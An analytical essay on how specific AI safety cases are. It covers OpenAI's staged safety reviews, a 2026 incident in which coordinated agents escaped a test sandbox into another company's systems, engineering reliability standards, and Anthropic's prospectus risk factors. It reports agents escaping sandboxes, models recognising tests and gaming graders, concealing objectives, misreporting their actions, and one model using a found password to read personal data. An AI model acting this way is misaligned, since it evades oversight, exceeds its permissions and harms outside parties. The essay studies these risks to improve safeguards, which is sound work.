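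The technical guidelines are vaguer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends monitoring with "high recall", meaning that it catches most of what it should. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and one that catches 99.9% could both fit that description, but the first misses 200 times as much. OpenAI also recommends thresholds for how often a model may recognise that it is in a test, but doesn't give any. The guidelines leave such numbers to each run's safety case, which is reasonable if somebody sets them before the run starts.

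A dissent is useful only if its author feels free to write unwelcome things. Soon after publishing the guidelines, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't settle this dispute, but they could judge the dissents better if OpenAI published how many dissents had changed or stopped a training run.

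By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It relies more on containment and monitoring during research and, as access widens, more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and reach. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so a reader can't tell which ones the group sees.

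According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has a mechanism that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. That figure is specific enough for anyone with access to check by timing it, but someone must first decide to give the instruction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not dismiss the alert within another 30. If those limits still apply, a dangerous run could continue for an hour after a concern surfaces before anyone gives the instruction. The safety case needs a figure for that whole delay, and another for how often a dangerous run raises no concern.

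OpenAI has also shown that a bad result can stop a release. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Its head of safety systems explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The previous model served as a kind of threshold. That threshold is weak if OpenAI uses it alone, because a model could be no worse than its predecessor and still be too dangerous if the predecessor was.

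Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level", at which the model could cause severe harm without mitigations. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. The safety case must show that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level. The framework is therefore much more specific about what triggers a review than about what would make a model fail one. Governance bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council approve the company's response, so the framework doesn't specify who decides in a particular case.

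### Would a specific safety case have exposed the mistake at OpenAI?

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together during a cybersecurity test and got into another company's production systems. Sam Altman called it OpenAI's "most severe" incident so far, according to Asianet Newsable. The incident is a good test of whether specific safety cases would help, because OpenAI's documents from before and after it show several assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

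The first, which OpenAI has since given up, was that sandboxing alone would contain the agents.

OpenAI had also assumed that most of the danger comes with release. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models that reached "Critical". "Undermining Safeguards" was still a research category. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covered externally deployed models, but internal ones only in some cases. Rules like these are poorly suited to internal cybersecurity tests, because the model has no users yet and the test is supposed to measure the danger.

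OpenAI may never have written down the third assumption, that a model would stop when it met an obstacle. The long-running model that OpenAI paused after its failures in internal use had found a way past the limits of its sandbox during an evaluation, where earlier models had given up and returned to the user. OpenAI described this on 20 July, several weeks after it had restored limited access, so it must have known about the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face.

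Suppose that OpenAI had kept a safety case for its cybersecurity tests, with this entry: "No agent in a test can reach a computer outside the sandbox. This claim is void if any of our models gets past a sandbox's limits anywhere in the company." The earlier escape would have voided the claim, and before July somebody would have had to stop the tests or explain why these sandboxes were different. That would not have guaranteed a better decision, because the sandboxes may well have been different and an engineer could honestly have kept the claim. OpenAI's actual response to the escape concentrated on the model that had misbehaved, which is natural when no document connects one team's incident with another team's assumption.

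The entry might still have missed the danger of many agents working together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers let a single agent try to escape 300 times and it never succeeded. By the rule of three, they could be 95% confident that its chance of escape was at most about 1% per attempt. But if 500 agents each make one attempt with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one escapes is over 99%. Agents that share their discoveries are not independent, and one success could let out all the others. The operating conditions should include the number of agents and whether they can communicate, which an author who had only tested one agent at a time might easily have left out.

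A specific safety case would probably have exposed the assumption about the sandbox if it had covered testing and been kept up to date. A case written for the release of a finished model would not have exposed it. Even the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express notes, so a narrow reading could exclude a stand-alone test like the one that went wrong. OpenAI has closed much of this gap in practice. Help Net Security reports that its new monitoring covers evaluations with tools as well as training, and the November account includes testing in the research stage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also decided to rewrite its safety rules, which it considered out of date.

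### Do developers have good reasons to be vague?

Developers can give three reasons for leaving details out of what they publish: security, speed and the immaturity of the science.

Publishing a detailed description of a safeguard can help people defeat it, and publishing details of training can help competitors. METR accepted both as grounds for redaction when it examined Anthropic's redactions. These grounds justify withholding details from the public, but not leaving them out of the unredacted version. METR found that even the unredacted version of Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning didn't define the word "complex". Thresholds are also less sensitive than methods. An attacker who learns that a monitor must catch 99% of some kind of misbehaviour still doesn't know which 1% it misses. OpenAI has published its 30-minute and 35-second limits, so it evidently considers some exact figures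 safe to reveal.

Companies may also be able to tolerate more outside scrutiny than they usually allow. Those that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its publication, though METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Frequent model releases make it hard to keep a safety case current. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), OpenAI's research chief told staff in July 2026 that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, described a culture of "perpetual sprints". Anthropic's pilot began with the company's most capable model. Anthropic published it in late October, but it described the risks as they had stood in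 the summer. To cover newer models, the pilot defined a range to which its argument should still apply. This is sensible but depends on showing that the newer models are similar enough.

A rushed developer might run fewer tests, but it has little excuse for not deciding in advance which results would be unacceptable, since that may take a few people an afternoon. Skipping this step can also lose more time than it saves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and Help Net Security reports that monitoring takes extra computing equal to about 20% of that used by the activity it covers. With better safety cases, OpenAI would still have had to pay for stronger safeguards, but it could have built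 them without stopping so much other work.

The best of the three reasons is that the science is immature. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model has hidden goals, and OpenAI is right that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. The company has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until such definitions exist, a developer that demanded an exact probability for every hazard would get invented figures, like the number of attempts a year in the uplift model.

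Developers could have avoided most of the faults METR found without any new science. They don't need a theory of hidden goals to count survey answers correctly, say how long a "complex" task is, or mark the evidence their conclusion depends on. A developer that can't estimate how often its monitors miss deception can still write down how many planted cases they caught, what kind of cases these were, and who decided that the result was good enough to go on.

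## Which engineering standards of precision fail for AI systems?

An engineer from aviation or the chemical industry would probably consider a count of planted deceptions modest evidence. They would probably also ask an AI developer for a failure rate, a safety integrity level for each safeguard, a record that traces every requirement to the code that meets it, and a statement of the operating conditions. These have made other safety cases easier to check, but they depend on assumptions that are often false for AI models. A developer who supplies them anyway may write a safety case that looks precise but can't be tested.

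### Failure rates

An engineer who says that a type of valve fails once every 100,000 hours assumes that next year's valves and conditions will resemble last year's, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If both assumptions hold, anyone can test the claim by counting failures.

Software doesn't wear out, so its failure rate means something slightly different from a hardware failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that a program gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input, and its failures look random only because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. The rate therefore describes the program and its inputs together, and if either changes, the old rate may be wrong.

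A developer may replace an AI model several times a year, and the safeguards around it may lag behind. According to Help Net Security's account of the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, a monitor keeps evaluating a new model against the old one's behaviour until someone updates the monitor's rules. If the monitor caught 99% of misbehaviour last month, that figure may not hold on the day the model is replaced, when the developer most needs it.

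Separate programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose three separately written programs each get 1 input in 1,000 wrong, and the majority decides. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million. But if all three fail on the same 1 input in 10,000, the majority is wrong about 100 times in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that at the very low failure rates that matter, no experiment can justify assuming independence. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. Copies of one language model are even less independent, because they are the same program.

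Developers can at least measure how similar the errors are. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a study in which Anthropic researchers looked at models' answers to the same problem over many attempts. On harder tasks, the errors varied more from one attempt to the next, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a model several times and take a vote. Kinne objects that the study's method needs tasks with a known right answer, and that much of the work organisations give to models has none.

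Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't choose their inputs at random. If a filter misses 1 harmful request in 10,000, someone who tries 10,000 variations has about a 63% chance of finding one that gets through, and can then reuse it and post it online. The developer's figure may still be accurate for an average request, but it will understate how often attackers succeed.

A failure rate remains a good standard for harm that arises in ordinary use of a fixed version, such as the hospital's wrong doses.

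### One failure in a billion hours

Even when all the assumptions hold, testing cannot establish a very low failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single unit that just met it would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 units running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

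*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes a similar calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of that.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe that the reliability people demand of critical software often lies near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They think demonstrating such reliability is more often the obstacle than achieving it. A Bayesian calculation makes the difficulty clear. If someone starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, treats all rates as equally likely, and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *s* hours without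 one is

> *t* / (*t* + *s*)

A thousand clean hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand.

Extrapolating from a trend is not a practical alternative. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the chance of a wrong answer fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as they removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement. But the later bugs would cause errors so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Such a trend is even less reliable for an AI model, because retraining can introduce new faults while it removes old ones.

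AI developers can test many more copies of a system at once than aircraft makers, who could seldom afford to test more than ten units. A developer with a million copies of a model could accumulate 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. However, someone also has to check whether each answer was right. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month in use, and testers can try it ten times a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to show that it meets the aviation requirement. Those tests would produce about 14 million answers, and an expert who needed a minute to check each one would take more than 100 working years.

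Rare failures matter for AI because so many people use the same model. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, says that a problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. For example, a model that misbehaves in one conversation in a million has about a 1% chance of doing so in an evaluation of 10,000 conversations. If it has 100 million conversations a day in deployment, it will misbehave in about 100 of them.

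For rates like these, a safety case has to rely on something besides testing, such as a limit on what the system can reach. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". A hospital's requirement of a 2.5% miss rate is well within those levels.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen broke this assumption by selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Somebody at Volkswagen had arranged this, so investigators could look for the instructions, but a model may learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it.

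By 2026 developers had seen models reason about their tests. *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the Hugging Face incident, notes that OpenAI described some of its agents' behaviour as "metagaming", which includes reasoning about the evaluation itself. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, writes that some of the agents developed a mistaken theory of how the grader worked. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, attributes this kind of behaviour to how developers train models. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training produces models that seek high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

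Because of this, a large test can provide much less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without misbehaving. The rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 0.1%. But if the model recognised 2,700 of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only 300 runs provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognised all 3,000, the test provides no evidence about real use, and neither would another 3,000 runs of the same kind.

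A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, so recognition alone doesn't refute a claim. The developer should state how often the model appeared to recognise the tests and whether it behaved differently when it did. This only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognise a test without revealing it in what it writes. Records from actual use are better evidence here, provided that someone can spot the failures in them.

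### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for a safeguard. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, defines four levels. Engineers calculate the risk reduction they need by dividing the estimated risk without the safeguard by the risk they decide they can tolerate. A safeguard that acts on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, must reduce the risk at least tenfold for SIL 1 and at least 10,000-fold for SIL 4. The level determines how rigorously engineers have to design and test the safeguard.

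The hospital group could use this method for part of its problem. It has 2,000 wrong doses a year and tolerates 50, so it needs a 40-fold reduction, which is within SIL 1. It could assign that reduction to software that blocks any dose that differs from the drug chart. Engineers can test this single function with planted mismatches. For SIL 4, the software would have to catch about 30,000 in a row. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

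The group could not assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to the language model for avoiding wrong doses, because writing doses is part of the model's normal work and no separate component inside it prevents wrong ones. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests has the same difficulty, since the training changes the same network that answers harmless requests.

Engineers also often multiply the risk reductions from several safeguards. If an automated monitor misses 1 harmful code change in 100, and a human reviewer also misses 1 in 100, together they should miss 1 in 10,000. This is true only if their misses are independent. Help Net Security reports that when an AI agent submits code, the reviewer also reads the agent's own explanation and tends to accept it. If 1 harmful change in 200 comes with an explanation good enough to fool both the monitor and the reviewer, at least 1 in 200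 will get through, which is 50 times as many as the multiplication predicts.

Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful about safety integrity levels (SILs), though they acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about them. They see a possible equivalent in the levels that AI companies already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, and would like industry standards for the individual hazards within each level. The resemblance is fairly loose, because the companies' levels describe what a model can do and which safeguards it then needs. A SIL also limits how often the safeguard may fail, and such a limit would make an AI company's claim easier to refute.

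Feakins and colleagues cite one AI result that looks like a measured risk reduction. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction would qualify for SIL 1 if it held in use. But the figure comes from tests, and part of the improvement could disappear outside them if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested.

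### Tracing requirements to code

Makers of aircraft software rely less on failure rates than outsiders might expect. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from things like program structure or how quickly developers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods did not give results anyone could trust. The standard relies largely on disciplined development, including traceability, which means that an engineer must be able to go from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

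Engineers must also trace each part of the program back to a requirement, and explain or remove any part that has none. This lets them find functions that nobody asked for.

This works because a person decided what each part of the program should do. Training produces a language model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, and an engineer can't point to the ones that implement "never leave out an allergy". Tracing from the model back to requirements fails even more completely, because nobody can list everything a model can do and remove whatever no requirement mentions. The abilities developers worry about most, such as escaping a sandbox, are often ones they never asked for.

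Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, won't fill this gap soon. Feakins and colleagues expect them to struggle with large general-purpose networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical for much simpler software. Research on models' internal workings, which Feakins and colleagues mention as one source of qualitative evidence, may eventually restore part of the trace.

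In the meantime, developers can trace a requirement to the training process. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. One hazard is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers can penalise that recommendation during training, and a reviewer can follow the link from the clinical hazard to the penalty. But the penalty shows only what the developers wanted the system to learn, and the system may learn something else, as Christiano's examples of cleverer cheating suggest. The developers still have to test whether it recommends vasopressors for patients with high blood pressure.

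Ordinary code can also become harder to trace when AI agents write it. An agent that misunderstands a requirement may write the wrong code and then a test that the wrong code passes. The record would look complete, with a requirement, an implementation and a successful test. Help Net Security similarly describes how an agent's consistent blind spots can gradually enter the tests meant to catch them. Someone who has not seen the agent's code should write at least some of the tests.

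### Operating conditions

Limiting a safety claim to specified operating conditions makes it easier to support. A developer of driverless cars might claim safety only on certain streets in dry weather, and program the cars to drive only under those conditions. The claim then doesn't cover snow, but this is harmless as long as the cars don't drive in it.

The hospital can do the same with its drafting tool by limiting the claim to notes on adult inpatients and having the software reject a child's record. The maker of a general-purpose assistant has a harder choice. It could claim safety for "help with office work", but a user can ask the same assistant about chest pain, and the safety case would not cover the answer. If the maker broadens the claim to everything users might ask, nobody can test a representative sample. It could also restrict the assistant to office work, but that would remove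 much of what people buy it for.

Some developers might limit the damage an error can do rather than the subjects a system handles. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) takes this approach for a future model that learns honesty partly by arguing against another AI. One of the sketch's four main claims is that the deployment context tolerates some errors. If researchers use such a model to propose experiments, a bad proposal might waste a week, whereas one bad command to a power grid could black out a city. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to predict every question but does need a good argument that the errors are not coordinated, because a model could do serious damage through many small mistakes that push in the same direction.

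Agents raise a further difficulty because they can change the conditions in which they operate. A car can't change the weather it drives in, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through their own actions. A safety case should therefore not assume any condition that the system itself can remove. For an agent, "has no access to outside computers" is a safety claim as well as an operating condition, and the developer has to provide evidence for it.

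### Should AI developers borrow these methods?

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at York, accept many of these problems and expect many quantitative techniques to work poorly for frontier AI. They still think AI developers should use safety engineering's basic methods, including hazard analysis, evidence from the system's whole life, and an explicit decision about residual risk.

They illustrate the last of these with the danger that a model could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The training data are too large for the developer to remove all the relevant information. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to make it refuse, adds deliberative alignment because the feedback is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, so the risk owner has to decide whether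 to accept that too. None of these steps requires a failure rate, and a reviewer can see what the developer tried, in what order, and which new problem it accepted.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues write that giving AI tasks once done by people "fundamentally challenges" standards based on a high degree of control over systems and their environments. They still think established safety norms are relevant. Their BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded, is a template for a safety case about the whole system in which a model operates. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, "integrated" means connecting the technical claims to the social and organisational ones, and "grounded" means linking the evidence to actual hazards. The argument includes claims about a general-purpose model, the surrounding system and ethics.

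This structure exposes assumptions that a claim about the model alone can hide. One such claim is that a model could enable a non-expert to develop a biological threat. Habli and colleagues point out that the harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and access to the necessary resources. A safety case that states this can include controls on laboratory supplies as well as on the model. However, other people run most of the controls on supplies, and an AI company can't promise that they will work.

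In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that these methods can be applied so readily to highly capable systems. Long is a PhD student in York's own safety assurance community, so he is familiar with the methods. He argues that anyone who tries to apply them immediately runs into the unsolved scientific problems that researchers study as "agent foundations", the theory of what agents are and how they behave.

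Long argues that nobody knows how to settle the system boundary, the operating conditions or the intended use for a highly capable AI system. Engineers draw the boundary around the parts they are responsible for and treat everything else as the environment. Long explains that if they draw it too tightly, some risks never get addressed, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for risks they cannot control. Engineers then normally argue that the system is safe under particular operating conditions and for its intended use, leaving out deliberate attacks.

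The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of this disagreement. Autio asks whether "the agent" in that case was the model's weights, one running copy, the copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group communicating through shared infrastructure. The answer affects what a developer would fix. The developer might build a stronger sandbox around each copy if each is a separate system, but cutting the connections between copies matters more if the group is the system. OpenAI had meant the runs to be independent, but the agents used an internal package manager, which distributes software to them, as a message board.

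An engineer could have found that connection without a theory of agency. An STPA team that drew the control structure would have had good reason to ask what the copies shared, and the package manager belonged to OpenAI. In this respect the incident supports the York engineers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the broader claim that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge, though its two authors say they have no special expertise in AI.

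Long's argument gets stronger as models become more capable. The team could have listed the package manager because people knew it existed. A better model might find a channel that no engineer knows about, and a diagram drawn beforehand would not show the real boundary. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler warned designers of critical computer systems that accurate reliability analysis needs few interacting components and simple interactions between their failures. A system of thousands of agents that can invent ways to cooperate meets neither condition.

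Residual risk also becomes harder to handle. Feakins and colleagues note that if there is even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, its severity appears to be infinite, and so does the risk. They suggest reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. This does not quite solve the problem, because if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing its probability is ever grossly disproportionate, and nobody could release anything. Assigning a finite severity avoids that, but the probability still has to be estimated. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance to 8, but no test described here could distinguish between those two probabilities.

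Which methods survive depends partly on who is right:

| Method | If the York engineers are right | If Long is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Developers can use it for frontier models, with new hazards added | It can still find hazards, but its coverage depends on a boundary that nobody can justify |
| Evidence from the whole life of the system | It supports the argument for release | It remains useful, because a record of an earlier escape matters wherever the boundary is |
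| Explicit residual risk | A named person accepts a risk that the developer has described | The name still matters, but the person may not know what they are accepting |
| Integrity levels | They could become a basis for industry standards | They suit ordinary safeguards with one defined job |
| Operating conditions | They limit each claim to a stated context | They work only where something outside the model enforces them |

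The left-hand column is probably right throughout for the hospital's drafting tool, because the tool has a limited job, ordinary software can control what it reaches, and the hospital can measure the errors that matter. Long's concerns apply to systems that can act on their own and find routes their developers did not foresee.

Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He agrees in part with Feakins and colleagues that a decision about deployment comes too late, though one of his reasons is that models a company never releases can still be stolen. He wants a science of risk assessment, but in the meantime he would restrict AI development directly, for example by prohibiting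 companies from using any AI model made in the past six months for AI research and development.

That is a prescriptive rule, like the two-hour fire wall on an oil platform. An inspector could check it from a model's date and a record of its use. That check would not show that a seven-month-old model is safe.

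## Why is wording that satisfies the law not enough for a technical claim?

American securities law has discouraged boilerplate for decades, but a company can follow its rules carefully and still publish nothing that a test could refute. These rules now affect developers of frontier models, since Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public.

### Three legal meanings of "specific"

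Suppose that the supplier of the hospital's drafting tool also goes public in the United States. Its prospectus has to follow Regulation S-K, the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 105 of these rules covers risk factors. A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it risky, put each under a heading that adequately describes it, and concisely explain how it affects the company or its shares. Item 105 discourages risks that "could apply generically to any registrant or any offering", and a company that includes them anyway must put them at the end, under "General Risk Factors". The supplier might write:

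> Our software may record wrong drug doses, and clinicians may fail to correct them. This could harm patients, damage our reputation and reduce our revenue.

This would probably satisfy Item 105, which only requires text that sets a company apart from companies in general. A furniture company could not write the same thing, but any other maker of AI scribes could, whether the doctors who use its product miss 1% of wrong doses or 60%. A reader of a safety case needs text that sets the product apart from a similar one with worse safeguards, which is much harder to write.

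The supplier may also forecast, for example, that 500 hospitals will use its tool by 2028. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements". The statements must identify important factors that could make the results differ materially from the forecast. The supplier could warn that hospitals may cancel their contracts if doctors miss too many errors.

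The members of Congress who settled the act's final text explained in their report that boilerplate warnings would not be enough, but that a company keeps its protection even if it leaves out the factor that eventually makes the forecast wrong. That is reasonable for sales figures, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a business. In a safety case, however, an omitted factor could lead to a patient's death.

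The act doesn't protect forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, so it doesn't protect those in Anthropic's prospectus. Courts judge such forecasts under an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", which also protects companies that give specific warnings.

The third standard applies to people who accuse the supplier. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who alleges fraud to "state with particularity" its circumstances, which courts usually take to mean who, what, when, where and how. An investor might allege that on 12 May the chief executive told a conference in Boston that doctors correct nearly all wrong doses, although nine days earlier she had received an audit in which they missed 40%.

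That sentence is about as definite as a good claim in a safety case. But a judge deciding whether a complaint is particular enough assumes that the facts in it are true. The detail is there so that the chief executive knows what she has to answer. The complaint might still have passed if the investor had left out the 40% and written that the audit had found frequent errors.

Each of these standards requires wording that fits a particular company, forecast or accusation and gives somebody fair notice. None requires the writer to choose a measure, set a threshold or run a test. The supplier could sincerely believe that doctors catch nearly every error, warn investors that they might not, and meet every standard even though doctors miss 40% of errors.

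The rules even give the supplier a reason to be vague. Investors can sue if it writes "Doctors miss at most 2.5% of wrong doses" and the true figure turns out to be 8%, but no audit can prove "Clinicians may fail to correct them" wrong. A cautious lawyer would therefore keep only the second sentence, while a safety engineer would keep the first because an audit can check it.

Securities law can require companies to report numbers when people agree on how to calculate them. Under Item 305 of Regulation S-K, larger companies must quantify their exposure to changes in interest rates, exchange rates and prices. One permitted method is to state how much the company would lose if those rates or prices changed by a hypothetical amount, normally at least 10%. No comparable rule covers an AI model's errors, although counting the wrong doses an AI scribe records is probably no harder than estimating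 losses on foreign currency.

### Anthropic's risk factors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the prospectus for its share sale. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages are risk factors, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). Item 105 requires a summary of no more than two pages when the risk factors exceed 15 pages, and Anthropic's are about six times that 15-page threshold. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

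Readers can learn little from the length about how dangerous either company's products are. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate" and complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic warns of catastrophic or existential risks if AI systems were, among other things, "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". The passive voice matters to a checker because it leaves out who would allow this, and Anthropic is an obvious candidate.

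Many of the warnings end with harm to Anthropic. For example, its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". Item 105 requires this focus because a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. A harm therefore matters in a prospectus only to the extent that it hurts the company. Investors might lose nothing if a faulty safeguard caused injuries that nobody could trace to Anthropic, while a scandal without any victims could be a material risk.

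Parts of the filing are much more definite. According to Hindustan Times (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It also described incidents in which four models reached external computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left internet access on by mistake. One model found a stored password, used it to become an administrator of someone else's system, and read an individual's personal data. Anyone with the logs could check whether these statements are true. But they describe past events, and Anthropic is far less definite about what might happen next.

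The SEC does not vouch for anything in Anthropic's prospectus. On the cover, the company has to state that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff do review such filings and ask companies to clarify or add things, but this is closer to checking that a filing is complete than to testing whether its claims are true.

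### What a safety case would have to add

One of Anthropic's risk factors concerns its use of its own models, which write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that misaligned behaviour could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

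This is a frank admission, and an investor learns something important from it. But "may decline" would be true if Anthropic's tests went from catching 99% of hidden misbehaviour to catching 98%, or to catching 50%. It would also be true if nothing declined at all. To turn the warning into an entry that someone could check, Anthropic would have to add at least the following, here with invented details:

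- The version of the model, the code it may change and the number of copies that work at once. A model that corrects spelling on the company's website needs different safeguards from one that edits the training software.
- A narrower hazard. For instance, the model puts a weakness into the training software and describes the change as routine, and a reviewer approves it.
- A mitigation and the reason it should work. A second model, which cannot see the first one's explanation, examines every change before a person does.
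- A measure, such as the share of planted weaknesses that get past both the second model and the person.
- A threshold that someone set before the test. If the limit is 2%, the testers have to plant 149 weaknesses and the reviewers have to catch them all to show with 95% confidence that they meet it.
- A warrant, which would explain why the model could not hide a weakness of its own better than the testers hid theirs.
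- The events that would void the claim, such as a new model, and the name of the person who would then suspend the model's access.

Most of these need only a decision or some work. But the warrant may be impossible to write convincingly at present, because Anthropic has just said that its models are getting better at concealment. A safety case that left the warrant blank would still be more useful than the risk factor, since a reader could see that the other safeguards depend on something nobody has shown.

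The risk factor does resemble one part of a safety case, a defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt Anthropic's tests. But it isn't attached to any claim. A September draft of the prospectus had an even clearer example, which Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes from a Reuters report. Anthropic wrote that models' possible awareness of being evaluated "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In a safety case, that sentence would appear next to each test it weakens.

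NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also tells investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. No developer of any product could guarantee that. A safety case would record one of those judgement calls, the evidence for it, and the result that would have changed the decision.

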